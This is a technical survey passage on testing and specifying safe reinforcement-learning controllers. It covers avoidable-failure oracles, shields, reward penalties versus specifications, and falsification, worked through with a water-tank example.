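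Planning researchers have many fast methods for computing optimistic bounds, which are values at least as good as the best achievable one, but these bounds don't help confirm a bug. Suppose a tester wants to know whether run A's cost of 70 is higher than necessary. The lowest possible cost is 0 if the tester ignores the safety rule, but the lowest cost of a run that keeps the rule might still be 70. The tester has to find a compliant run with a lower cost, such as Lean's inflows of 20, 0, 20 and 0 litres, which cost 40 under normal demand. That 40 is a pessimistic bound, a value that some policy can certainly achieve. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that a tester who has only these two kinds of bound can confirm a bug only by finding a pessimistic bound better than the policy's own value. Using the bounds to compare the state with a second state doesn't remove this requirement.

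Optimistic bounds can still rule out a bug in the controller. If the pump cannot meet a demand of 100 litres even at its maximum, the tester can discard that case without looking for a better controller.

In the paper's experiments, the researchers tested neural-network policies on standard planning problems, where a failure meant not reaching the goal. In some of these problems, later actions can undo any earlier one, so a plan always exists and every failure is a bug. Three others contain dead ends, and for these the researchers wrote programs that determine exactly whether a state has a solution. A solution existed for 4.6 per cent of the test states from which the policy failed in a floor-painting problem, 1.1 per cent in a block-stacking problem and none in the third. The researchers generated the test states with random walks, which could lead into dead ends that the policy itself would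 have avoided, so these figures don't describe normal operation. But they show that most of the failures a tester finds this way can be unavoidable.

### Comparing an easier state with a harder one

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) shows how to confirm avoidable failures without a planner. If a controller fails from one state but succeeds from a harder one, the failure was avoidable.

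A controller is at fault for failing from a state if another policy would have succeeded from it. One way to show this is to find a state s from which the controller succeeds and a state t, at least as easy as s, from which it fails. State t is at least as easy as s if, for every policy, there is a policy that succeeds from t whenever the original policy succeeds from s under the same random events. So if the controller succeeds from s, some policy would have succeeded from t.

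The argument also works with probabilities. The lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from t is no higher than the lowest achievable from s, which is no higher than the controller's own failure probability from s. So if the controller fails more often from t than from s, it fails more often from t than it has to.

In the tank example, a forecast demand of 70 litres is easier to handle than one of 80. To avoid a violation when demand is 80, a controller must add at least 40 litres, so when demand is 70 it could add 10 fewer and leave the tank at the same level. Suppose a controller adds 50 litres when the forecast is 80, but only 10 when it is 70. The tank finishes at 20 litres in the first case and runs empty in the second. Because the controller avoided a violation in the harder case, the tester can conclude, without calculating the right inflow, that the second violation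 was avoidable.

This is a form of metamorphic testing, which software testers use when they don't know a program's correct output but know how its outputs for two related inputs should compare. Eniser and colleagues applied it to controllers that had already learned to play three simulated games well. They ran eight 24-hour tests per game. The table gives the average number of failed runs per test that the basic method confirmed as avoidable.

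| Game | Task | How the researchers made a state easier | Avoidable failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Drive along a two-lane road without crashing | Remove a car ahead | 71.2 |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower the ground | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker | Walk over rough ground without falling | Smooth the ground | 13.3 |

Highway is simple enough for an exact calculation, which gave 79.8 avoidable failures among the same test states, so the comparison method found about nine in ten of them. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the failures from the test states were unavoidable. A tester who treated every failure as a bug would therefore have counted at least twice as many bugs as there were.

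The comparison cannot show that a violation is the controller's fault if the controller also fails from every harder state the tester tries, even if a better controller would have succeeded. The researchers therefore changed each state only slightly. They designed the changes by hand, and the proof holds only if the changed state really is easier.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automated the comparison for deterministic planning problems. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, explain the comparison in terms of solution costs. If one state has a solution that costs at most 5, and a second state is easier by at least 2, then the second has a solution that costs at most 3. A policy that incurs a cost above 3 from the second state has a bug there. This is consistent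 with the proof by Steinmetz and colleagues, because the comparison uses the relation between the two states to derive a new pessimistic bound.

### Failures that only hindsight could have prevented

A simulator usually generates its random events from a number called a seed, so rerunning it with the same seed reproduces them. Eniser and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of avoidable failure. A state is a bug if the controller is more likely to fail from it than some other policy would be. A run is a seed-bug if the controller fails and some other policy would have succeeded with the same seed. That other policy may be better only for that seed, so a seed-bug does not always indicate a bug.

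For example, suppose the tank's controller has no forecast. Demand in step one is 20 litres in 96 per cent of runs, 90 litres in 1 per cent and 0 in 3 per cent. Demand in later steps is always 20 litres. The table shows the level after step one for two possible inflows, with violations in bold.

| Inflow in step one | Demand 0 (3%) | Demand 20 (96%) | Demand 90 (1%) | Probability of a violation |
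|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 50 | **0** | 1% |
| 50 | **100** | 80 | 10 | 3% |

If the controller adds 20 litres and demand jumps to 90 litres, the tank runs empty. This run is a seed-bug, because adding 50 litres would have left exactly the required 10. But the starting state is not a bug, because the controller could not have predicted the jump and no inflow has a violation probability below 1 per cent. Always adding 50 litres would cause violations three times as often.

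A controller with an accurate forecast could have added 50 litres only in the runs that needed it, so the same violation would have been a bug. Whether a violation is avoidable depends on what information the alternative controllers are allowed to use.

Seed-bugs are useful because they take fewer runs to find. The researchers needed 50 runs to estimate each failure probability, but only one run per state to check for success under a given seed. In LunarLander, 98 per cent of the seed-bugs found by the basic method also passed the test for a bug. Most did in Highway too, but there the full test found an average of 553 bugs, compared with 71 seed-bugs. The full test also examines states from which the controller happened to succeed under the one seed tried.

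The larger number is less certain because the full test compares each state with up to 500 harder ones. An unlucky estimate for the easier state or a lucky one for a harder state could make the test report a bug that doesn't exist. Eniser and colleagues leave confidence limits for these estimates to future work.

### Finding the decision that caused the failure

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) study systems in which an action can have several outcomes with no stated probabilities. They call a state safe if some policy avoids failure from there whatever the outcomes. A safe state is a bug if the tested policy could still fail from it. Knowing that a state is a bug doesn't tell an engineer which later decision to correct, so they also define a fault as a decision that could take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one.

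When the tank's demand can reach 60 litres in every step, adding only 40 litres in step one is a fault because it could lower the level to 30, below the kernel's minimum of 40. If demand stays at 60, the level ends at 0, but the later decisions are not faults because the tank has already left the kernel.

The researchers' program finds faults by working backwards from the end of a failed run, checking whether each state was safe and reusing earlier results. In one test problem, a truck must not drive past the end of a line, although its brakes may fail to respond. Across all the problems, the program's main algorithm found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the failed runs, and nearly always exactly one. Checking a single state usually took a fraction of a second. However, the program needs a model that lists every possible outcome of each action, which many simulators of physical systems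 don't provide.

Jain and colleagues also asked how much of the policy would have to change to avoid failure. Departing from the original policy at most once in any run is enough for some bugs, but not for a considerable share of them.

A definition that requires safety under every outcome can fail to count a poor controller's violations as bugs. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a 100-litre demand. Lean never starts a step with more than 50 litres, and no inflow would be enough to meet that demand. Every state in which Lean has to make a decision is therefore unsafe, so none of its violations counts as a bug, even though it breaks the rule in about 7.8 per cent of runs and Reserve would do so in only a few runs per million. The probability-based definition of Eniser and colleagues still counts Lean's starting state as a bug.

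### Using bugs to improve a controller

Once a tester has found states that the controller handles badly, the controller can be trained on them. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested controllers repeatedly during training and started some of the later training runs from the bugs they found. They used a broader definition of a bug, in which a controller earns less reward from an easier state than from a harder one in every pair of test runs, so their results concern performance in general rather than safety violations.

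Among controllers with similar rewards, this training clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of the six tasks, slightly reduced it in two more, and had mixed results in the other two. It also produced high-reward controllers a little less often. The researchers suggest that a controller can forget how to handle ordinary starting states while it practises on difficult ones, and that it may overfit when there are only a few bugs to practise on.

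An engineer can also use bugs to choose between existing controllers. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing the final policy from many versions saved during training. The simpler method chose the version that solved the most validation problems, and the other also considered how many bugs each version had. In an elevator-scheduling problem, considering bugs reduced the share of test states with a confirmed bug from 67 to 48 per cent. In a transport problem the share fell from 30 to 21 per cent, but in several others it hardly changed. These bugs include plans that reach the goal inefficiently, so most of them would not be safety violations.

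*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for testing reinforcement-learning controllers and includes the most recent application of the 2022 comparison method, on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole. The researchers made states easier by reducing the pole's starting angle, and found more than 100 cases in which the controller balanced the pole from the larger angle but not from the smaller one. This extends the method to a new task but doesn't repeat the original three experiments, and the number of bugs alone doesn't show how often the controller fails.

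Cart Pole also shows how a plausible comparison can go wrong. A pole that leans left while swinging right is returning to vertical. If the tester sets its angle to zero but keeps the swing, the pole will start to fall to the right, so the "easier" state may be harder. This may matter little in Cart Pole, where a good controller can usually recover from a nearly vertical start, but in a system where recovery is harder, a tester would need to check that the supposedly easier state is easier.

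### How a shield finds the last chance to prevent a violation

A shield prevents faults while the system is running, rather than looking for them after a failure. The shield on the hot-water tank, which blocks the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, has to act before the tank is in immediate danger. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

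A game built from two automata can identify the last moment at which the controller can still prevent a violation. One automaton represents the safety rule and the other represents what the environment can do. In the game, the environment chooses each observation and the controller chooses each action. The winning region is the set of game states from which the controller can keep the rule whatever the environment does. It is the viability kernel for the worst case that the assumptions about the environment allow.

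A program can compute the winning region by elimination. It starts with every state that the rule permits and repeatedly removes those in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set, until no such states remain. For our tank with a demand of up to 60 litres, the rule requires 10 litres at the last reading, so the program removes levels below 20 at the reading before, then levels below 30 at the one before that, and so on back to the starting level of 50. The shield then allows only actions certain to keep the system in the winning region. The actions it blocks in that region are the ones Jain and colleagues would call faults.

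The game for the hot-water tank has 602 states. Its shield also protects the lower limit by keeping the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the valve must stay closed for three seconds once it closes. Up to 3 litres can flow out in that time, leaving as little as 1 litre in the tank.

Alshiekh and colleagues calculate the shield from a finite description that includes everything the real system could do. The description doesn't have to be a complete model of the environment, and the calculation doesn't use probabilities. The description may also include behaviour that never happens, but this makes the shield more cautious than necessary. For example, it may block an action because the water level might fall, even if the level would have stayed the same. The researchers prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the description could then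 cause a violation.

### Why a certifier might count every violation

Someone who has to certify the whole water system could reasonably ignore the question of fault. If the written assumptions allow a demand of 100 litres in step one, the system violates its specification, even though no controller could have prevented it. The remedy is to change the design. A starting level of 60 litres, or a pump that can add 60 litres per step, would leave the required 10 litres after such a demand. Once the design makes every violation avoidable, any violation that remains is the controller's fault, and testers no longer need to check whether it was avoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues partly agree, writing that conventional failure testing makes sense if failures are "avoidable by design".

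An "unavoidable" violation may still be the controller's fault, because the word describes only what is possible from a given state. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a cliff cannot stop, so that state is not a bug in any controller, but the controller may have driven the car there. A tester who starts simulations from arbitrary states could dismiss the crash as unavoidable and miss a fault that tracing the run back to its real starting state would reveal. A tester could also make the opposite error, by reporting a violation when the controller has a bug in a state it can never reach from any permitted starting state. Such a bug doesn't violate the specification.

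Designers can't always make every violation avoidable, because they don't control everything around the system. No car, for example, can avoid every collision that other drivers might cause. As with unbounded noise, the certifier then has to narrow the assumptions or accept some rate of violations. Knowing the lowest rate that any controller could achieve helps the certifier set a sensible limit. In the example without a forecast, that lowest rate is 1 per cent. A controller that always adds 50 litres in step one has a rate of 3 per cent, so better training could remove up to two-thirds of its violations. If the certifier's limit were 0.5 per cent, no amount of training would be enough, and the water company would have to make some other change, such as giving the controller a demand forecast.

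## Can a penalty in the reward replace the specification?

The simplest way to make a controller follow a rule is to subtract points from its reward whenever it breaks the rule. If the penalty is large enough, breaking the rule never increases total reward, so training for reward alone should produce a controller that complies. The engineer would then have one objective instead of two and could use any standard training algorithm. Whether this works depends on what the engineer knows about the system and how strictly the rule has to hold.

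### The case for a penalty

Many researchers start from the reward hypothesis, which is associated with Richard Sutton. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a background assumption of reinforcement learning. If the hypothesis is right, some reward must capture safety, because safety is one of those purposes.

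Such a reward is easy to find for the water tank. The best compliant plan has a return of −40, and the best violating plan, which is never to pump, has a return of 0. If the designer subtracts a penalty p from the return of every run that breaks the range rule, no violating run can have a return above −p, so any p above 40 makes the best compliant plan the best overall. A penalty of 1,000 works as well as one of 41 because the best plan never incurs it.

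In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result for systems with a set of failure states. They use the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can still avoid failure. For any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure from every state in the kernel and earns as much of the original reward as any safe controller can.

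The proof compares leaving the kernel with staying in it. Suppose that a system outside the kernel always fails within T steps, and that no step there earns more than R. The penalty then arrives after at most T steps, when discounting has reduced it to no less than pγᵀ. Leaving is worse than staying if

r_out + γ[R(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) − pγᵀ] < r_in + γV_min.

Here r_out is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead into the kernel, r_in is the lowest reward for any action that does, and V_min is the lowest return that the best safe controller achieves from any state in the kernel. The left side falls without limit as p grows and the right side doesn't change, so some finite p satisfies the inequality.

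The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that the reward and the time to failure outside the kernel are bounded. Many smooth models in continuous time don't have a bounded time to failure, because a system that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. The theorem also concerns optimal controllers. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the optimal controller.

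Even under these assumptions, the penalty may have to be very large. If failure comes 100 steps after the decision that caused it, the designer has to multiply the penalty by 1/γ¹⁰⁰ to offset the discounting. This factor is 2.7 at γ = 0.99 but about 38,000 at γ = 0.9.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time while driving to the far end of the shelf, and +1 per unit of time while falling off, until it hits the floor. With the settings in their plots, each time unit of delay reduces a reward to 37 per cent of its value. To keep the robot on the shelf, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one time unit, and 295 if it takes five. They therefore advise penalising the earliest sign that failure has become inevitable, which here would be crossing the edge of the shelf.

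The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In a second example, a satellite has to reach an equilibrium orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it receives a reward only at the equilibrium, any positive penalty is enough. If the designer rewards every position near the equilibrium, whatever the satellite's speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite that is certain to fail can still collect reward as it passes through. If the reward is lower for high speed and for thrust, the penalty has to be 136.

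Penalties also have some support in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on the Safety Gym tasks in which penalty methods both found useful controllers that met the constraints and outperformed constrained algorithms such as constrained policy optimization.

### When the violation is only a possibility

The calculation for the tank changes once chance is involved. Suppose a free spring usually keeps the tank within its limits, but fails in a fraction q of runs, without warning and too late for the pump to help. A controller that relies on the spring never pumps. It saves 40 compared with the best plan that always complies, and it breaks the rule with probability q. Its expected return is −qp, so the compliant plan is better only if qp is greater than 40, which means

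p > 40/q.

| Probability that the spring fails | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 |
| 0.000001 | 40,000,000 |

For each value of q there is a penalty that works, but no single penalty works for every q. The designer has to know q, or at least a lower bound on it, before choosing the penalty p. This difficulty doesn't arise in a deterministic system, because each plan either violates the rule or doesn't, and a penalty of 40 is enough.

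The same calculation applies to Lean and Reserve, the two controllers that face random surges in demand. Reserve's average cost is 63.2, including refills after surges, and Lean's is 40. Lean therefore saves 23.2 but breaks the rule in 7.8 per cent of runs, so Reserve has the higher expected return only if the penalty exceeds about 299. If the probability of a surge fell to 0.0001 per step, the penalty would have to exceed about 50,000.

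Accepting a small risk of a violation is reasonable when the damage has a price and the company is willing to pay it. If an empty tank does 4,000 worth of damage, spending 40 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of it wastes money, and a controller that relies on the spring has made the right choice. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rule that the controller must never break, because no saving justifies violating such a rule.

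Increasing the penalty also doesn't help if violations are too rare to appear in the training data. If q is one in a million, there is a 90 per cent chance that the spring will never fail in 100,000 simulated runs, and the penalty then has no effect on training, whether it is 40 or 40 million. If the spring does fail in one run, a penalty of 40 million changes the average return by hundreds of points, which can hide the differences of 10 or 20 points that the program needs to learn to pump cheaply.

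Penalties also work poorly when the specification allows some violations. Suppose the company accepts an empty tank in 5 per cent of runs, and demand is fixed, as in the original example. The cheapest controller that meets this limit chooses at random, pumping nothing in 5 per cent of runs and following the best compliant plan in the rest, for an average cost of 38. With a penalty p, a controller that pumps nothing in a fraction θ of runs has an expected return of

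−40 + θ(40 − p).

If p is below 40, the best choice is θ = 1, and the controller always violates the rule. If p is above 40, the best choice is θ = 0, and it never does. At exactly 40, every value of θ has the same return, so training could end with any of them. No penalty makes 5 per cent the only best choice. Massiani and colleagues make this argument with a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to problems where some risk is acceptable.

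### A reward that works for every set of probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so the controller has to learn by trial and error. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask for a translation from rule to reward that doesn't require knowing them. The designer has to write the reward from the states, the actions, the starting state and the rule alone. The translation is correct if, for any transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of complying with the rule. This setting has no pumping cost, and runs never end.

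Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward meets this condition for all rules of the form "eventually reach the goal", even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run. The proof carries over to safety rules. In that version, the controller chooses between two options at the start. If the first is certain to fail and the second is perfectly safe, a correct reward must give the second a higher return. Now suppose the first option has a small chance of staying safe forever, and the second has a tiny risk of failure at every step, so it is certain to fail eventually. Only the first option might now comply with the rule. But the returns have barely changed, because the second option will probably fail only after thousands of steps, when discounting has made the rewards negligible. If the changes in probability are small enough, the second option still has the higher return.

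Averaging the reward over an endless run instead of discounting it removes this obstacle. The designer gives a reward of 1 for every step before the first violation and 0 for every step from then on. The long-run average is 1 if the run never breaks the rule and 0 if it ever does, because a finite number of early rewards doesn't affect an endless average. The expected average is therefore exactly the probability of compliance, whatever the transition probabilities are. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for all simple safety and reachability rules. The designer would still have to choose a weight to trade compliance off against the cost of pumping.

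They also discuss methods that translate more general temporal-logic formulas by adjusting a parameter, such as a discount factor. For each system, these methods are correct once the parameter is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities. The designer therefore faces the same difficulty as with the penalty of 40/q.

### Why endless safety is fragile

The difficulty comes partly from the rule itself. Alur and colleagues adapt an earlier example in which a tiny change in the probabilities reverses the best choice. Suppose a controller can hold a machine in its current state, with a small risk h of failure at each step. It can instead make a move that destroys the machine with probability 1 − h and otherwise makes it safe forever.

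| Choice | Safe for 1,000 steps, h = 0 | Safe for ever, h = 0 | Safe for 1,000 steps, h = 0.0001 | Safe for ever, h = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Gamble | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If h is zero, holding never fails. If h is 0.0001, about 90 per cent of runs are still safe after 1,000 steps, but every run eventually fails, so the gamble is more likely to stay safe forever. An engineer whose machine has to last 1,000 steps would hold in both cases. At h = 0.0001, the gamble is better only if the machine has to last more than about 92,000 steps, and over that many steps either choice will almost certainly fail.

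This fragility also affects learning. A common standard for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, the algorithm keeps proposing policies as it gathers experience, and with high probability, at most N of those policies can be more than ε worse than the best one. N can depend on the size of the problem and the required accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety specifications.

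The proof uses two systems that look the same until a failure occurs. In one, the first action has no risk of failure and the second has a small risk at each step. In the other, the risks are swapped. No policy is close to the best in both systems, so the algorithm has to find out which one it is in, which it can do only by seeing a failure. Suppose an algorithm has a claimed bound of N = 1,000. If the risk is one in 20,000 per step, the algorithm has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure in its first 2,001 steps, and until it sees one it can only guess which system it is in. A larger N doesn't help, because the same argument works with a smaller risk.

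### Which rules a controller can learn with a guarantee

In concurrent work on the same problem, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula of linear temporal logic is learnable with a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run complies. "The level stays in range for four steps" is finitary, but "the level always stays in range" and "the level eventually reaches 85" are not.

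For formulas without such a horizon, they construct pairs of systems in which the informative event has a probability p per step. If the algorithm may fail with probability at most δ, the number of samples it needs is at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 161 samples at p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. It applies even to an algorithm that can jump to any state and try any action there. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply as p fell.

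A time limit removes the problem because events too rare to observe then have little effect on the probability of a violation. A risk of one in a million per step adds at most 0.1 percentage points to that probability over 1,000 steps. If the guarantee allows an error of 1 percentage point, the algorithm doesn't need to find that risk. Without a time limit, the same risk makes a violation certain eventually, so an algorithm that misses it can be completely wrong.

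The tank's rule covers only five readings, so it is learnable in this sense. But the guarantee allows some error in the probability of compliance. A controller that relies on a spring with a one-in-a-million chance of failure is well within an error of 1 percentage point, yet it still breaks a rule that every run must satisfy. A time limit therefore makes learning possible, but it does not make any fixed penalty large enough to enforce the rule.

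Knowing more about the system can also solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that regains a guarantee if someone supplies the smallest transition probability in advance. The same information would be enough to set the penalty for the tank. If the spring's probability of failure is either zero or at least 0.01, any penalty above 4,000 is enough.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

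Most training algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, an order of preference over policies, or an order of preference over runs. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. A pump with two power settings gives a simple safety example of each kind, if the state does not record earlier settings or use.

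Suppose the controller may run the pump at high power by day or by night, but not both, because the motor would overheat. Three of its four possible policies are acceptable. If the reward makes all three equally good, high power must earn as much as low power by day, and also by night. High power at both times then earns the same total, although it is the one unacceptable policy. An example from Abel and colleagues has the same structure, and they point out that a reward can rank the unacceptable policy last if the other three needn't be equal. Here the designer could reward low power slightly more than high power, both by day and by night.

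Some orders over policies cannot be expressed by a reward, even when no policies are required to have equal value. Suppose the pump must run at high power at exactly one of the two times, because too little pumping is also dangerous. Low power by day must then be better than high power if the pump runs at high power at night, and worse if it runs at low power at night. A reward for the daytime setting that ignores the night setting cannot satisfy both conditions.

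Suppose a controller may use an emergency pump once between services but not twice. In a ranking of runs, those with no use or one use should be equally good, and those with two uses should be worse. But if a single use never lowers the return, whenever it happens, then two uses don't lower it either.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies tasks closer to the specifications used in safe reinforcement learning. It requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to pick out the best one. Its main result is that a single reward can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights. A limit on violations is not a weighted sum of this kind, as three invented controllers show. The company allows at most 5 violations per 1,000 runs and, within that limit, wants the lowest cost.

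| Controller | Violations per 1,000 runs | Average cost | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0 | 60 | 2 |
| Cheap | 6 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose each violation per 1,000 runs adds w to the cost. Balanced ranks above Cautious only if 50 + 5w is less than 60, so w must be below 2. Cautious ranks above Cheap only if 60 is less than 10 + 6w, so w must be above 8.3. No weight satisfies both conditions. Under the limit, the first five violations don't affect the ranking and the sixth decides it, whereas a weighted sum adds the same penalty for each. Skalse and Abate prove that such a constraint has no equivalent reward except in special cases, for instance when every policy meets the limit. The same is true of a strict priority, under which any gain in safety outweighs any saving.

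A second group of tasks involves risk aversion. Ten hours without water on one day may be much worse than one hour on each of ten days, because people can store enough water for an hour. To reflect this, the penalty for the tenth hour must be larger than for the first. A Markov reward can't penalize the two hours differently unless the state records how many hours have passed. Skalse and Abate prove, for discount factors of at least 0.5, that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore can't make large losses count disproportionately by rewriting the reward, though exceptions are possible if the system can produce only some of those runs.

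The last group, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what the controller could do as well as what it does. Examples include requiring a robot to always be able to return to its starting point and keeping the tank in its viability kernel. With demand fixed at 20 litres, the kernel includes every level down to 10. If demand can reach 60, the lowest level in the kernel after step one is 40. A designer who knows the demand can penalise the right levels, but a penalty that is right for one kind of demand is wrong for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward exists for any modal task in any one system, but that no single reward works in all systems, except in trivial cases.

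### Why the positive and negative results are compatible

These theorems seem to disagree about whether rewards can express safety, but they set different requirements and assume different knowledge.

| What the reward must achieve | What the designer knows or assumes | Is there such a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Make one chosen deterministic policy optimal | The policy | Yes |
| Make every optimal controller avoid failure where possible | Deterministic dynamics and a bounded time to failure | Yes, with a large enough penalty |
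| Maximise the probability of endless safety | Everything except the probabilities | Not with discounting, but yes with a long-run average |
| Rank every policy correctly under a limit on violations | The whole system | Only in special cases |

The first row is a result that Skalse and Abate mention. A designer who already has the desired policy can make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action that matches it and 0 for any other. They consider this too weak a definition of success, because training on a complex problem rarely finds the optimal policy. The reward also has to guide the program correctly among the imperfect policies that training does find.

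In the tank example, a penalty of 41 makes the best plan a compliant one, with a return of −40. But never pumping has a return of −41, while run C, which follows the rule, has a return of −160. A training program that has found only these two behaviours would choose never pumping, which empties the tank. For every violating run to rank below every compliant one, the penalty has to exceed 320, because the most wasteful compliant run has a return of −320. A penalty of 41 is therefore enough for a program that finds the best plan, but a penalty above 320 is safer for one that may not.

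A designer can work out both numbers by hand for this small tank. In a larger system, the designer would need to know which violating plan earns the most reward, which compliant plan earns the least, and how probable each rare event is. Usually nobody knows all of this before training.

### Adding the rule's memory to the state

Some of the examples that no Markov reward could express are inexpressible only because the state omits information. If the state recorded whether the emergency pump had already run, the designer could penalise the second use. A reward machine adds this kind of memory systematically. It is an automaton like the monitors that check temporal-logic formulas, except that it also outputs a reward. Alur and colleagues define it as having a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them as the system changes, and a separate reward function for each internal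 state.

To train with a reward machine, the program combines the tank's state, which is the water level and step number, with the monitor's state. The monitor for the tank's timed rule, that a level above 75 must be back at 75 or below within one step, has the states Calm, Alert and Broken. The designer keeps the pumping cost in the reward and subtracts p when the monitor first enters Broken. In run D, this happens at the last reading, so the return is −130 − p.

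In the combined system, the reward with the penalty is an ordinary Markov reward, so standard algorithms can use it. The conversion leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. However, the finished controller has to keep running the monitor, because the best action can depend on whether the monitor is in Calm or Alert. The designer also has to decide what happens after a violation. If the penalty applies only once, the controller has no further incentive to lower the level after breaking the rule.

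A reward machine lets the reward depend on past events, but the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, p, with the probability of a violation, q, in mind. Alur and colleagues' impossibility result for discounted rewards also applies to reward machines.

### Training on the robustness margin

Another approach is to calculate the reward directly from the formula. The robustness margin, the signed distance between a run and the boundary of its specification, is a natural choice because its sign shows whether the run complied. *Reinforcement learning with temporal logic rewards* introduced this method in 2016 for robots with continuous movements. The margin depends on all the states together, so the program calculates it for each complete run and uses it as the run's only reward.

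In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a robot arm with three joints had to reach a goal and stay there without touching two obstacles. One of the hand-written rewards used for comparison gave 5 for each step at the goal and subtracted 2 for each step inside an obstacle. With this reward, a shortcut that spends two steps in an obstacle and reaches the goal one step sooner gains 5 and loses 4, so it raises the total reward by 1. With the margin, reaching the goal sooner can't make up for a collision. The margin is the smaller of the margins for the goal and for the obstacles, so it is negative for any run that enters an obstacle.

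The paper reports that robots trained on the margin learned faster and ended with higher margins than robots trained on hand-written rewards. The higher margins are weaker evidence than they seem, because the groups were compared by margin and only the first had trained on it.

Recent work, such as Adalat and Belardinelli's numerical monitors and Singh and Saha's smoothed score, has mostly tried to make rewards of this kind easier to learn from. But a controller trained on its own specification can still violate it. Training may fail to find a compliant controller, as happened when Singh and Saha gave the Hopper robot a more demanding speed requirement. A smoothed score may also have the wrong sign, as Singh and Saha's does for both tank runs that violated the specification.

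Even with the exact margin and perfect training, the program maximises an average across runs, so good runs can make up for bad ones. Taking the minimum prevents this only for readings within a single run. Suppose one tank controller has a margin of 30 in 95 per cent of runs and −10 in the other 5 per cent, while a second always has a margin of 20. The first scores higher, with an average margin of 28, although it breaks the rule in one run out of 20 and the second never does.

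The trade-off between safety and cost also returns when the designer adds another objective. If the reward is the margin minus the pumping cost, run B, which empties the tank, scores −10 − 30 = −40 and ranks above run A, which scores 20 − 70 = −50. Multiplying the margin by a weight larger than 4/3 reverses the order of these two runs, but the designer then has to choose a weight again.

An engineer therefore still has to test the controller's runs against the original formula, whatever reward it was trained on. Alur and colleagues list this independent check as one advantage of writing a logical specification. The tests have to cover conditions that were rare in training, because a violation that occurs once in a million runs will probably not appear in the training data or in a few thousand random tests.

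## What does a counterexample search look for, and what does its result show?

Testers search for rare violations by choosing the conditions that a simulated controller faces and using the outcome of each run to decide what to try next. Engineers call this falsification. It needs a rule for deciding whether a run failed, a set of permitted conditions and, in most methods, a number that measures how close each run came to failing.

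### Three tasks for a tester

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. They write x for the sequence of disturbances in a run, f(x) for the resulting sequence of states, and p(x) for how likely the disturbances are. The controller and simulator stay fixed, so the tester can vary only the disturbances. A tester who also wants to vary the starting state can treat it as the first disturbance.

The table applies the tasks to Lean, the tank controller that always adds 20, 0, 20 and 0 litres. Lean breaks the rule whenever demand surges from 20 to 40 litres, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening in each step.

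| Task | In symbols, for a specification φ | Result | Result for Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | find any x with f(x) ∉ φ | one violating run | for example, surges in all four steps |
| Most likely failure | maximise p(x) over all x with f(x) ∉ φ | the most probable violating run | one surge, in any step (probability 0.0188) |
| Failure probability | P(f(x) ∉ φ) | a number | 7.8% |

Falsification ignores probabilities, so it may return a run that an engineer could reasonably dismiss as too unlikely. For example, surges in all four steps happen only about once in six million runs. The most likely failure is a better guide to what needs fixing first. A certifier who has set a limit on the share of runs that violate the specification needs the failure probability.

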